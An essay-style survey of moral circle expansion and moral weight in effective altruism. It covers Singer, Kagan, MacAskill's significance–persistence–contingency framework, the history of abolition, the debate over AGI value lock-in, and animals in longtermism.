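# Moral circle expansion and the moral weight of non-human minds in MacAskill and effective altruism

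## Moral status, moral weight and the moral circle

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society counts for their own sake. Moral circle expansion is an increase in the kinds of beings inside it, or in how much those beings count. Writers in the effective altruism movement, including the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, use the idea to discuss people not yet born, farmed and wild animals, and minds that may one day run on computers. Including such different beings requires comparing benefits to one kind with benefits to another, and much of the disagreement is about how to make that comparison.

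Effective altruism is a research field and a social movement whose members look for the ways of helping that do the most good with given resources, and try to act on them. Scholars at Oxford first formalized the idea, and tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction. One of its principles is impartiality, which means giving no extra weight to people or issues merely because they are similar to us or nearby. This principle leads the movement to consider animals. Nearly 10 billion land animals live and die in US factory farms each year, about 1,400 times as many as pass through pet shelters. Yet the shelters receive around $5 billion a year, while advocacy to end factory farming receives $97 million.

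Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future should be among the main moral priorities of people alive today. MacAskill began by giving away over 10% of his income, mainly to global health charities. As he recounts in Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), he became convinced only over time that future generations, who have no say in present decisions, were among the best people to help. He argues that future people count, that there could be lots of them, and that people alive now can make their lives go better. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects that longtermism does not follow from these premises. Philosophers also count, there could be many of them, and their lives could go better, but nobody concludes that philosophers are a key priority. Including a group in the moral circle, whether future people or hens, does not settle how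 much priority it should get.

MacAskill's (2022) bestseller *What We Owe the Future* makes the longtermist case to general readers. It covers how people have changed the course of history, the risks of extinction, collapse and stagnation, population ethics (the part of moral philosophy about creating new people), and whether the future will be good or bad on the whole. Animals matter to that last question because they are most of the world's sentient inhabitants, and an answer that leaves them out could easily be wrong. The book's *Supplementary Materials* therefore include a report on vertebrate neuron counts, one possible basis for weighing animals against people.

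### Three questions that people run together

A being is a moral patient if it matters morally for its own sake. A coffee mug is not a moral patient, because damaging it can wrong only its owner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal is a moral patient only if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. The usual criterion is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some philosophers think that agency, meaning having desires and plans, would also be enough, even without feeling. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* treats that claim as more controversial, and sentience as probably enough by itself.

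**How well or badly can its life go?** A being's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel at a moment, usually stated relative to a human's. Its total capacity for welfare is that range multiplied by its lifespan. The two are easy to confuse. The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan once remarked that he wouldn't give up a single day of human life for a whole extra lifetime as a fly, and inferred that a fly's life holds less than one ten-thousandth of the welfare in a human's. But a fruit fly lives about 30 days. As Rethink Priorities points out in a follow-up report, Kagan's preference shows only that a fly's day holds less than a thirtieth of the welfare in a human day. The rest of the gap comes from the difference in lifespan. Welfare range also differs from the welfare a being actually experiences, since an animal could have an enormous range and spend its life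 in a narrow band near the middle.

(This way of putting things assumes that welfare consists of good and bad feelings. Other theories identify it with satisfied desires, or with a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship, and on those theories the best and worst feelings are only part of the story.)

**Do equal interests count equally?** Suppose a hen and a human are both in pain, and the pain is just as bad for the hen as for the human. Someone could still hold that the human's pain matters more. This is a claim about moral status, the standing of a moral patient, which comes in degrees on some views but not on others. People who seem to be discussing moral status are often discussing welfare range instead. Someone who says that a hen "matters less" may only mean that a hen can't suffer as much.

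"Moral weight" is the loosest of these terms. In this report it means the factor that converts one being's welfare into units comparable with another's, but authors use it differently. Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, describes it as roughly the adjustment that makes the impact of an animal charity comparable with that of a human one. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* introduces research in which an animal's moral weight is its capacity for welfare. That definition depends on some contested assumptions, including that welfare consists entirely of feelings and that equal amounts of welfare count equally. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, in a Literary Hub extract from *The Moral Circle* (2025), uses the phrase for how much a being has at stake in its life.

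### Singer's circle

The image of the circle goes back at least to the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote of benevolence spreading from the family to class, nation and humanity, and finally to the animal world. Singer (1981) used Lecky's passage as the epigraph to *The Expanding Circle* and argued that this spread is not accidental.

Singer argues that someone who defends her conduct to her group has to offer reasons the others could accept, and "it benefits me" isn't one. So she has to see her own interests as no more important than anyone else's. But "it benefits my society" is the same kind of reason at a larger scale, so she can't consistently reject the first and accept the second. If she follows this reasoning, she ends up with equal concern for all human beings. Singer thinks she can't stop there either, because a boundary at species is as arbitrary as a boundary at race.

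I think the last step needs more support than the others. An argument that starts from justifying oneself to an audience doesn't obviously apply to hens, because they can't demand a justification as foreigners can. The step depends on the claim of arbitrariness, which Singer had defended earlier in *Animal Liberation*.

Singer concludes with the principle of equal consideration of interests, which holds that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. The principle does not require equal treatment, because humans have interests in ideas, education and their future plans that a mouse cannot have. Nor does Singer say that the two lives are of equal value. The principle requires equal weight only where interests are similar, above all the interest in avoiding pain. He has written that pains "of the same intensity and duration are equally bad," whether a human or an animal feels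 them.

Singer limits the moral circle to sentient beings. He argues that if you try to imagine being a tree that is cut down, you find nothing to imagine, because nothing anyone does matters to the tree. He is unsure whether oysters feel anything, and he allows that he might see no reason to extend the circle beyond sentience only because of the limits of his own time.

### Kagan's ranks

Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, calls Singer's position unitarianism, since it has room for only one moral status, and defends a hierarchy instead. His main argument has two premises:

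1. The features that underlie moral standing come in degrees, and some individuals have more of them than others.
2. Unless something special prevents it, those who have more of them count for more.

It follows that people count for more than animals, and that some animals count for more than others. A unitarian can accept the first premise and reject the second. She holds that greater mental sophistication often gives a being bigger interests, and that there is no reason to count that sophistication a second time.

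Kagan also argues from cases. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach 10 and a human's 100. The mouse is at 9, close to the best life a mouse can have, and the human is at 10, which is miserable. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off must, other things equal, help the mouse first. Kagan finds this impossible to take seriously, and discounting the mouse's welfare for its lower status removes the problem. The philosopher Tatjana Višak agrees that the result is unacceptable but blames the theory of welfare that gives the mouse and the human such different maximums. The argument does not apply to people who simply add up welfare without giving priority to the worse off.

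Hierarchy also has awkward implications, and Kagan lists three. First, there could be superior beings who count for more than we do, which he finds humbling but acceptable. Second, humans with very severe cognitive impairments would have a lower status than other people. He softens this by giving some weight to the fact that they could have been persons, though it's hard to see why a capacity someone could have had should matter so much. Third, ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, so some of them should apparently count slightly less than others.

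Kagan replies to that last worry that moral rules have to suit agents with our limited knowledge and motivation, and such agents can't manage a finely graded scale. He expects about half a dozen levels at most. As an illustration, he puts persons at the top, then dolphins and great apes, then dogs and pigs, then rabbits and cows, then fish, reptiles and most birds, and insects last. He doesn't mean this as a defense of farming, and he calls the present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions."

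The dispute matters less when whole lives are at stake, because unitarians also think that a person usually loses more by dying than a mouse does. The two sides disagree about pains of equal intensity and length. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) ask whether the badness of pain depends on who feels it. They describe the unitarian view that it does not as common but generally implicit, whereas Kagan thinks common sense supports his own view.

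### The accounting

A simpler method is to ask people how many animals of a given species are worth one human life. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in 2019, and the median answers among his 50 respondents were 500 chickens and 4,000 lobsters. A commenter then tried to replicate the survey with 263 people and got 25 chickens and 60 lobsters. Rethink Priorities, which recounts both surveys, doubts that such intuitions reflect the moral truth and prefers to split the comparison into parts.

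Most of the literature does something similar, openly or not, and the parts usually amount to this:

**moral importance = number of beings × probability of sentience × intensity of feeling × duration × status multiplier**

Intensity here is the strength of the feeling on a scale where the human's pain is 1. It depends on the being's welfare range and how far along that range the event moves the being. The status multiplier is always 1 for a unitarian. For a hierarchist, it is lower for animals and could exceed 1 for a superior being.

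Suppose 100 hens and one human each face an hour of pain, and you can spare either the hens or the human. The human's side comes to 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The table works out the hens' side one assumption at a time, using figures I invented.

| Assumption added | Hens' side | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hens are just like the human | 100 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 100 |
| They are 80% likely to be sentient | 100 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 80 |
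| Their pain is a tenth as intense | 100 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 8 |
| Their status is a tenth of a human's | 100 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Their hour counts as an hour and a half | 100 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.1 | 1.2 |

The hens' total is well ahead until the status multiplier is applied, then falls behind, and is slightly ahead again after the change in the last row. Before that change, the break-even status is 0.125, and Kagan's ranking doesn't establish whether a hen's status is above or below that. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any of them distorts the total equally. The number of beings is usually the easiest factor to estimate, and it can be huge. Rethink Priorities puts the number of chickens slaughtered each year at about 69 billion, so even a small weight per bird can add up to a large total.

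The 0.8 is the probability that hens are sentient, not the fraction of a pain they feel. In the third row, 10 units are at stake if the hens are sentient and none if they aren't, so the probability-weighted average is 8. Applying the status multiplier can count the same difference twice. If you've already lowered the intensity because hens have simpler minds, you need a separate reason to lower their status as well.

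The formula also assumes that harms to different individuals add up. Sebo asks whether ten million ants could have more at stake than ten elephants. If harms don't combine across individuals, no number of ants could, but the same view seems to imply that ten very happy people are better than ten billion happy ones. Letting them combine implies that a large enough population of barely happy people would be better than ten billion happy ones. Sebo leaves open which view is right.

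That leaves duration. An hour can feel longer or shorter than it is, and some animals or digital minds might experience more time in an hour than we do. The last row of the table assumes that hens do and that this matters morally. Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that how long a pain feels makes no difference in itself to how bad it is. If he's right, the 1.5 goes back to 1 and you should help the human.

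## How moral circles widen, narrow and become fixed

Extending moral concern to one group does not reliably bring other excluded beings closer to inclusion, and people who care about hens do not always care about foreigners. Moral concern therefore differs from Singer's image, which suggests a single boundary that moves outward from family to nation to humanity to animals.

*The Moral Circle is not a Circle*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the pseudonymous writer Grue_Slinky, argues that beings can be distant from us in different ways. The usual picture puts you at the center of a graph, with other beings further out the more they differ from you, and you try to expand the circle to include them. But nationalism limits concern for foreigners, while impatience limits concern for people in the far future. For farmed animals the obstacle is what people eat, for wild animals it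 is the belief that whatever is natural is good, and for digital minds it is that silicon seems cold and lifeless. A campaign against the belief about nature might therefore do a lot for wild animals and very little for hens or digital minds. Many people also value kittens above bobcats and bees above locusts, which has little to do with distance from oneself.

Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles* lists about twenty dimensions that might affect concern, including place, time, species and substrate (the material a mind runs on). If one person cares about every animal alive today but hardly at all about the future, and another cares about all the humans who will ever live but no other animals, neither has the larger circle. A person's concern can also have gaps. For example, she may include animals but leave out criminals because she cares about blame as well as sentience. For these reasons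 Convergence Analysis prefers the term "moral boundaries," though it expects people who are generous along one dimension to be somewhat more generous along others.

Moral concern also varies in degree. Evidence that a society has started to care about a new kind of being isn't evidence that it gives more weight to the beings already in its moral circle.

### Gods, ancestors and cows

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that modern ethics has excluded about as many beings as it has included. His main example is gods. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state, and Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan on the road and heard him complain of neglect. The messenger's city made amends.

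The dead have lost standing too. In 1379 a bishop founded New College, Oxford, largely so that people would pray for his soul, and provided for ten chaplains. The college now has one chaplain and says two prayers a year for him. Snakes were once among the most common sacred animals, and Gwern asks what would happen to India's cows if the country gave up Hinduism. Societies have protected infants and fetuses more at some times and less at others. Early Roman law required fathers to kill deformed newborns, while later Roman law banned infanticide, with little effect.

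Gwern's complaint is partly about method, because people call the circle's widening progress but explain its narrowing by saying that whatever is now outside never really existed.

Sometimes the being that drops out of the moral circle never existed. Gwern himself quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that a man who puts away his mousetraps because he believes he has no mice isn't being humane. Likewise, someone who stops sacrificing to Apollo because he no longer believes in Apollo hasn't become callous. Gwern answers that believers neglect their gods too. Builders in Iceland may delay construction for the sake of elves, but then they go ahead.

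One commenter on Grue_Slinky's post would count a loss of moral concern only if it has to do with sentience. That excludes gods and graves, and arguably sacred animals, which people protected for their holiness. But a cow that loses its protection can suffer, whatever people's reason for protecting it. Prisoners are even harder to exclude, because nobody doubts that they exist and feel. Gwern cites an estimate that at least fifty thousand men wake up in solitary confinement in the United States every day.

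A comment on *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a summary of the essay on the same forum, helps to show how much of Singer's claim survives. If the circle consists of the kinds of beings that people regard as possible objects of concern, groups seldom fall out of it in modern Western societies unless people decide that the beings don't exist or don't feel. If the circle also includes how much concern those beings receive, it grows and shrinks all the time. The claim that the circle expands is defensible in the first sense for roughly the last five centuries, but that expansion is compatible with much worse treatment of the beings inside it. *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)* suggests that our ancestors would probably have built factory farms too if they had known how.

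A trend from one stretch of history doesn't guarantee its own continuation. Whether this one continues depends on what caused it.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that moral progress of this kind is not inevitable. To assess how much an event matters in the long run, he uses three quantities, which MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The significance, persistence, contingency framework*, define formally. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long the state of affairs lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which the event deserves the credit, because the state of affairs would not otherwise have existed. The three multiply:

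**value of an event = significance × persistence × contingency**

Suppose a campaign wins legal protection for hens that is worth 10 units a year and lasts 1,000 years (the numbers are invented). Without the campaign, someone else would have won the same protection 300 years later. The contingency is then 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3, and the campaign is worth 10 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 units.

If the protection instead lasts a million years, persistence rises a thousandfold, but contingency falls to 0.0003 because the campaign still only brings the reform forward by 300 years. The campaign is therefore still worth 3,000 units. If nobody else would ever have won the protection, contingency is 1 and the campaign is worth 10 million units.

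MacAskill and colleagues offer the framework as a heuristic and accept that other methods may suit other decisions. Contingency is usually the hardest of its three factors to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery.

### Why slavery ended

Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. In the best-known economic explanation, *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. The historian Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, while the claim about free-market ideas has held up better.

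MacAskill rejects the economic explanation for abolition and relies heavily on Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization that gives career advice, Brown said that slavery was still flourishing in many parts of the British West Indies when Parliament ended it. He said he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up because it had become unprofitable.

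In another version of the economic argument, industrialization would sooner or later have made forced labor useless. Brown replies that slavery always had uses beyond plantation labor. Slaves staffed the Roman bureaucracy, served in wealthy households and fought as soldiers, and owners exploited many of them sexually. Industrialization doesn't remove the demand for any of these uses.

Brown gives no weight to the theory that liberal ideas made abolition likely. As countries become richer and better educated, their people tend to move away from traditional values and toward individual freedom, and according to the theory, the end of slavery could have been one result. But the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and so was Rome. Brown also suspects that the theory often reverses cause and effect. The Royal Navy's turn against flogging, for example,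 came partly from the campaign against flogging slaves.

Brown thinks it was very unlikely that a movement to abolish slavery would appear at all, a view people sometimes summarize less precisely as the claim that abolition was an accident. People had doubted the morality of slavery since ancient times, but no one had organized to abolish it. Then the American Revolution made slavery a political question, and the loss of the colonies led some of the British elite to ask what had gone wrong with their empire. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important individual, was the first to think of a national public campaign against the slave trade, and he worked on it until it succeeded.

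Brown thinks some kind of success became far more likely once the movement existed. The campaigners had a permanent lobby, so they could take advantage when Parliament changed for unrelated reasons, as it did in 1806 and after the electoral reform of 1832.

Brown and MacAskill both see abolition as contingent, but, as Wyman-McCarthy observes, Brown emphasizes the unusual moment, while MacAskill emphasizes the choices of activists. MacAskill's hero is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados and then used guerrilla theater to shame slaveholding Quakers, decades before the movement began. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to imitate the abolitionists, because if their success depended mostly on the moment, equally brave people at another time would have achieved much less.

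### What the critics say about abolition

The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill attributes the end of slavery to moral change and leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. MacAskill's book mentions neither Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, nor Lincoln.

MacAskill's reply, in a passage that Schliesser quotes, is that enslaved people resisted throughout history, so their resistance doesn't explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain when it did. He finds it surprising that people who benefited from slavery turned against it. This is a good reason to study the Quakers, but it proves less than MacAskill needs. Even if resistance was constant, its success varied, since Haiti's revolution achieved what earlier revolts had not. And even if the moral change was surprising, that doesn't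 show it could have ended slavery without the soldiers and the huge sum Parliament paid slaveholders in compensation.

*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, accuses MacAskill of attacking a strawman of Williams's argument. MacAskill cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against the economic explanation, yet Blackburn said his own evidence was consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. MacAskill also draws his account of Lay from Marcus Rediker's biography but omits one of its main points, that Lay rejected the values of the market as well as slavery.

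These look like real faults in the scholarship. MacAskill's best defense is that his argument doesn't depend on whether capitalism and slavery were closely connected. It requires only that economic change would not have ended slavery without the campaigners. Brown accepts that the British economy had close ties to the plantations but still thinks economic forces would not have brought about abolition. He also says, however, that the link between abolition and the Industrial Revolution remains unsettled and that a new generation of scholars should re-examine it. MacAskill himself concedes that it is hard to judge how contingent abolition was, because it happened essentially once, in a single wave. His reading is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in it.

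### Pets and farmed animals

Most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about slavery sensed that it was wrong and did nothing about it. MacAskill thinks people now tolerate similar inconsistencies, such as eating factory-farmed meat. They buy meat from pigs that spent their lives in cages, though they would be horrified to see a dog kept that way. As Wyman-McCarthy explains, MacAskill wants people to act on the values they already have rather than adopt new ones.

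It's hard to find anything in the animals themselves that justifies the difference. *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* mentions evidence that Westerners lower their estimate of an animal's intelligence when they learn that people eat it. In that case, excluding the animal from moral concern helps to produce the belief that is supposed to justify excluding it.

An inconsistency like this is useful to campaigners because their audience already accepts the main premise. It also counts against the idea that reasoning alone widens the circle. On Singer's account, people who justify themselves to others come to accept principles that lead them further than they intended. Yet many people accept the principle for pets without applying it to pigs, and they seem able to continue that way.

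The comparison with slavery is weak in one respect. Brown points out that opposing slavery required almost no sacrifice from most Britons, since the plantations were overseas and anyone could sign a petition. Giving up factory-farmed meat changes what people eat every day. (The boycott of slave-grown sugar is a closer parallel.) The comparison is encouraging in another respect, because farmed animals already have a movement, and if Brown is right, getting one started is the least likely step. Beings without an organized movement, which may come to include many digital minds, are in a more precarious position.

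### Lock-in

Plant finds it hard to believe that slavery would never have ended. He notes that many people seem to have had the same ideas about women's rights, gay rights and animal rights around the same time, and infers that individual activists bring such changes forward by decades. Even if the early abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, he says, that would be a magnificent achievement, but it would not be evidence that anyone can shape the next million years.

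Brown's interview contains a partial answer. The movement for women's rights came directly out of the campaign against slavery, and the American civil rights movement helped to make the gay rights movement possible. Because earlier movements helped later ones, their successes are not independent evidence that moral change happens whatever anyone does. But Brown thinks there would have been some movement toward women's equality without antislavery, and he doesn't claim that slavery would have lasted forever. Plant's point about the million years still stands. If latecomers can always catch up, the only value of an early success is that it prevents a delay.

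MacAskill therefore needs a reason to think that latecomers might be unable to catch up, and he finds it in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work. Applied to the moral circle, the argument goes as follows:

1. Which beings a society includes has depended on events that could have gone otherwise.
2. Advanced AI could let those in power make their values permanent.
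3. If they do, the beings they exclude may stay excluded for as long as civilization lasts.
4. So changing which beings society includes before that point could matter for a very long time.

The conclusion also requires that the change last until values become fixed, and that it would not have happened anyway by then. The second requirement makes timing important. MacAskill says that AGI would matter enormously even if it were centuries away, because the values prevailing when it arrived could become permanent. But the later it arrives, the more time other people would have to widen the circle without our help.

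A small chance of lock-in could greatly raise the expected value of the first hen campaign. Suppose there is a 1% chance that values become fixed before the later campaign would have succeeded, so that without the first campaign the hens would never get their protection. The expected value of the first campaign is then 0.01 × 10,000,000 + 0.99 × 3,000, or about 103,000 units, compared with 3,000 without the possibility of lock-in. About 97% of that value comes from the 1% case. The history of slavery can make it plausible that values are contingent, but the expected value here depends almost entirely on the probability of lock-in.

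*AGI and Lock-In*, a supplementary report to *What We Owe the Future*, defends the second premise. It argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, far into the future. It would also be feasible to build institutions, run by AGI, that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This doesn't imply that anyone will do it. If the report is right, bad values could be preserved as faithfully as good ones, so a ruler who cared nothing for animals could preserve that indifference.

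### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of MacAskill's book but not with its treatment of lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that MacAskill confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and permits no deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, and long competition makes the fittest values the most common.

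Hanson thinks immortality does little to support MacAskill's most dramatic claims, which are about the takeover. A world of many competing immortals is easy to imagine, and immortal things also change. Cities and firms can outlive their members, yet their values often shift, and software that could last forever gets rewritten and decays. Hanson doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate component that stays fixed, as some people expect. The only scenario he finds remotely adequate is a single AI quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity, and he is skeptical of that too. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

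The best reply is that the argument doesn't depend only on immortality. A city's values drift because new people replace the old ones and no exact record of the original values controls what they do. Digital copies can be compared with an original and corrected, so an institution made up of AGI systems might check itself for drift, which no city can do. As for the aliens, a bad moral circle that lasted a billion years would still do serious harm, and that is a thousand times longer than the million-year view in the book's subtitle.

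This reply addresses stability but not takeover. MacAskill says that the transition need not be sudden, that many AIs might take over instead of one, and that conquest is perhaps the most likely route to a single dominant set of values. Hanson answers that MacAskill doesn't show how these slower scenarios would lead to permanent control. Hanson has the stronger argument here, because *AGI and Lock-In* describes what a dominant power could do with its position but doesn't explain how it would become dominant.

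Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedy is dangerous. MacAskill would like humanity to debate what a good society would be, perhaps for many centuries, before it does anything irreversible. He suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce such rules could itself fix values permanently. He also expects regulated competition to produce uniform values much faster than open competition would.

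MacAskill recognizes part of the difficulty in what he calls the lock-in paradox, which is that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that if everything were left to competition, the ideologies with the greatest military power would suppress the rest. That worry seems especially serious for the moral circle. A society that includes foreigners may gain workers, soldiers and allies, but one that includes hens mostly takes on burdens, so it has little competitive reason to keep including them.

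## Widening the moral circle compared with preventing extinction

People who want the long-run future to go well can try to ensure that humanity survives, or they can try to make its future better. Longtermists have mostly worked on survival, especially by trying to stop advanced AI from ending civilization. A smaller group argues for improving the future, particularly by widening the moral circle before values become fixed.

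Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral circles expand, made the case in 2018. He compared this work with AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI behave as its designers intend, because alignment was probably effective altruists' favorite way of reducing extinction risk. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The expected value of the far future is close to zero, and there is a significant chance that the future will be very bad.
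2. How good or bad it is depends heavily on which beings the powerful care about.
3. Hardly anyone works on widening the moral circle for the sake of the far future.
4. Such work is tractable enough to be worth doing.

He concluded, tentatively, that widening the circle should take priority over alignment.

### How good is the expected future?

The future's expected value could be close to zero because wonderful and terrible futures roughly cancel out once each is weighted by its probability. Anthis puts the chance that the moral circle never reaches all sentient beings at around 5–30%, though he admits he can't justify the figure. He agrees that the circle has tended to expand and expects elephants and chimpanzees to do well, but he worries about minds that are small, artificial or strange, such as a sentient program that mines asteroids and has no face. Powerful beings have always used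 weaker ones, and future ones might do so for labor, entertainment or experiments, or to threaten a rival who cares about the weaker beings.

Optimists answer that technology makes cruelty unnecessary. Factory farming is an inefficient way to produce food, and Anthis himself doesn't expect it to last into the far future. But greater efficiency only removes suffering that is inefficient. If sentient workers are the cheapest way to do a job, and punishment motivates them better than reward, then the efficient choice is to make them suffer. All of this is speculative, and Anthis says his disagreements with optimists mostly come down to intuition.

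80,000 Hours has argued that even a pessimist should want humanity to survive, because later generations will have more time to study whether civilization ought to expand or shrink. Anthis replies that survival keeps the bad options open too, so the argument depends on the optimism it is meant to support. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. If our successors would always recognize the bad future and end it, survival is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If they would end it half the time, survival is worth 25, and if they would never end it, 0. So the value of keeping options open depends on whether people in power would give up an arrangement that suits them in order to stop it from harming others. The treatment of hens gives some reason to doubt that they would. But extinction is permanent and a bad society might reform, so the argument still has some force for anyone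 who thinks reform is more likely than decline.

### A small chance of hell

Anthis later developed the case with the philosopher Eze Paez in *Moral circle expansion* (2021). Their ethical argument rests on the claims that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent and that humans currently leave some of them out of the moral circle. Someone who, like Kagan, gives some beings higher moral status than others can accept both claims.

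Anthis and Paez distinguish the moral circle people report from the one their choices imply. About 87% of American adults say that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans can, yet around 99% of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms. They don't expect societies to drop women or children from the circle again. They think stagnation is more likely, with the circle continuing to grow but never including everyone.

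To show how much a small risk of this could matter, they imagine choosing whether to create a new world. There is a 99% chance that everyone in it would have the best life imaginable, and a 1% chance that everyone would suffer more than any human ever has. If the suffering is exactly as bad as the happiness is good, creating the world has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of a perfect outcome. To refuse, you have to give suffering more than 99 times the weight of happiness.

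In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with others, MacAskill (2025) estimates that suffering should get about four to ten times the weight of happiness. At ten times, the new world with a 1% risk of hell is still worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. Not creating it would be better only if the risk of hell exceeded one in eleven.

Moral uncertainty gives Anthis and Paez another reason to refuse. They recommend weighting each moral theory by how likely you think it is to be right, at least where the theories measure value in comparable ways. Someone who is 90% confident in equal weights, but gives 10% credence to a view on which suffering counts 1,000 times as much, gets an average weight of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9, which is just enough to refuse. This also shows a weakness of the method, since a view she thinks is probably false has determined her choice.

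### Is the work neglected and tractable?

In 2018 Anthis knew of only one effective altruist organization, his own, that was explicitly committed to widening the moral circle for the sake of the far future. A broader definition would include the animal charities recommended by the movement's main evaluator. Their combined budget in 2016 was about $7.5 million, similar to the total of about $6.6 million for all work on AI alignment.

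His better argument is that self-interest should lead people to spend more on preventing extinction as the danger becomes clearer, because almost everyone wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe. No comparable group has a self-interested reason to spend money on hens or digital minds. Based on what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell estimate that the United States should be willing to spend over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country.

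The same fact makes the work harder, because it is easier to persuade people to protect themselves than to protect someone else at their own expense. Anthis concedes that alignment is probably a little more tractable and calls this the best argument against his position. He doesn't rely much on scale. Preventing extinction raises the future's value from 0 to perhaps 100, while widening the circle could raise it from −100 to 100, but he considers a twofold difference minor when estimates are this rough. His case therefore depends mainly on the future being worse than most longtermists assume, and on how few people are trying to improve it.

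### How much do animals change the totals?

In *Longtermism and Animals*, a chapter of the Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism*, the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit start from animals rather than unknown future minds. They point out that *What We Owe the Future* gives animals a single subsection. By their count, there are more than 100,000 vertebrates for every human, nearly all of them in the ocean. Besides chickens, people raise and kill around 90 billion fish and 1.5 billion pigs each year, and catch another one to three trillion fish from the sea. This yearly total exceeds the number of humans who have ever lived.

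The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave two reasons for leaving animals out of longtermist calculations: the effect of the usual longtermist projects on animals is very unclear, and including animals would probably change the totals by no more than a factor of 10 to 100, though he said this was far from obvious. Browning and Veit reject both. They see no special reason to be more uncertain about animals' future than about humans', and they think animals' numbers would outweigh any plausible discount.

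This report calculates that, with 100,000 animals per human, an average moral weight of a thousandth of a human's gives animals 100 times the total human weight, which is Tarsney's upper limit. At a tenth of a human's weight, they have 10,000 times as much. Tarsney's limit therefore holds for today's populations only if the average vertebrate, which is a fish, counts for a thousandth of a human or less.

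The ratio of animals to humans could be very different in the far future. Much of the far future's expected value may come from a small chance that humans settle other planets, and they might bring few animals with them. Browning and Veit say they have no simple reply. Settlers might farm animals for protein, or turn barren planets into living ecosystems, which would soon fill with animals. Nobody knows whether this would happen, so Browning and Veit's argument shows that Tarsney's confidence is unjustified, but it doesn't establish that animals will dominate.

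Tarsney's own factor of 10 would be enough to reverse some decisions, since a change of one order of magnitude is small only if the future's total value keeps the same sign. Suppose the human part of the future is worth 1 and the animal part is ten times as large but bad overall. The total is then 1 − 10 = −9, so making that future more likely does harm.

### What could people do for future animals?

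Browning and Veit divide the options into changing how many animals exist, changing how well they live, and changing human values.

Ending factory farming would reduce the number of miserable animals. Governments could stop subsidizing intensive farms, and companies could develop meat grown from cells. Some writers would also reduce the number of wild animals by destroying habitat, but Browning and Veit would rather improve those animals' lives where possible. People could also create more happy animals. If dogs can feel as much pleasure as people and need less to feel it, there is some reason to create dogs instead of people. Browning and Veit accept this implication.

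They consider improving animals' lives by reforming farms, managing wild populations and spreading genes that make animals happier. They also answer a possible defence of meat, that reformed farms are good because they create happy animals that would otherwise never exist. They argue that anyone who wanted as many happy animals as possible would keep large colonies of mice, which cost far less.

They favor changing values, because attitudes toward animals could influence all the other decisions and might last. An obvious objection is that attitudes have improved while treatment has become worse. They reply that growing human populations and the spread of intensive farming explain the decline, and that animals would be even worse off if attitudes were worse. That is plausible, and bans on battery cages and sow stalls support it, but it shows only that better attitudes help, not that they can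 keep up with growing demand for meat.

They also consider the view that helping humans comes first, since secure and well-governed people are more able to care about others, and they allow that this might be right. They conclude only that longtermists can't know whether human projects are best without including animals in the comparison.

### Survival and flourishing

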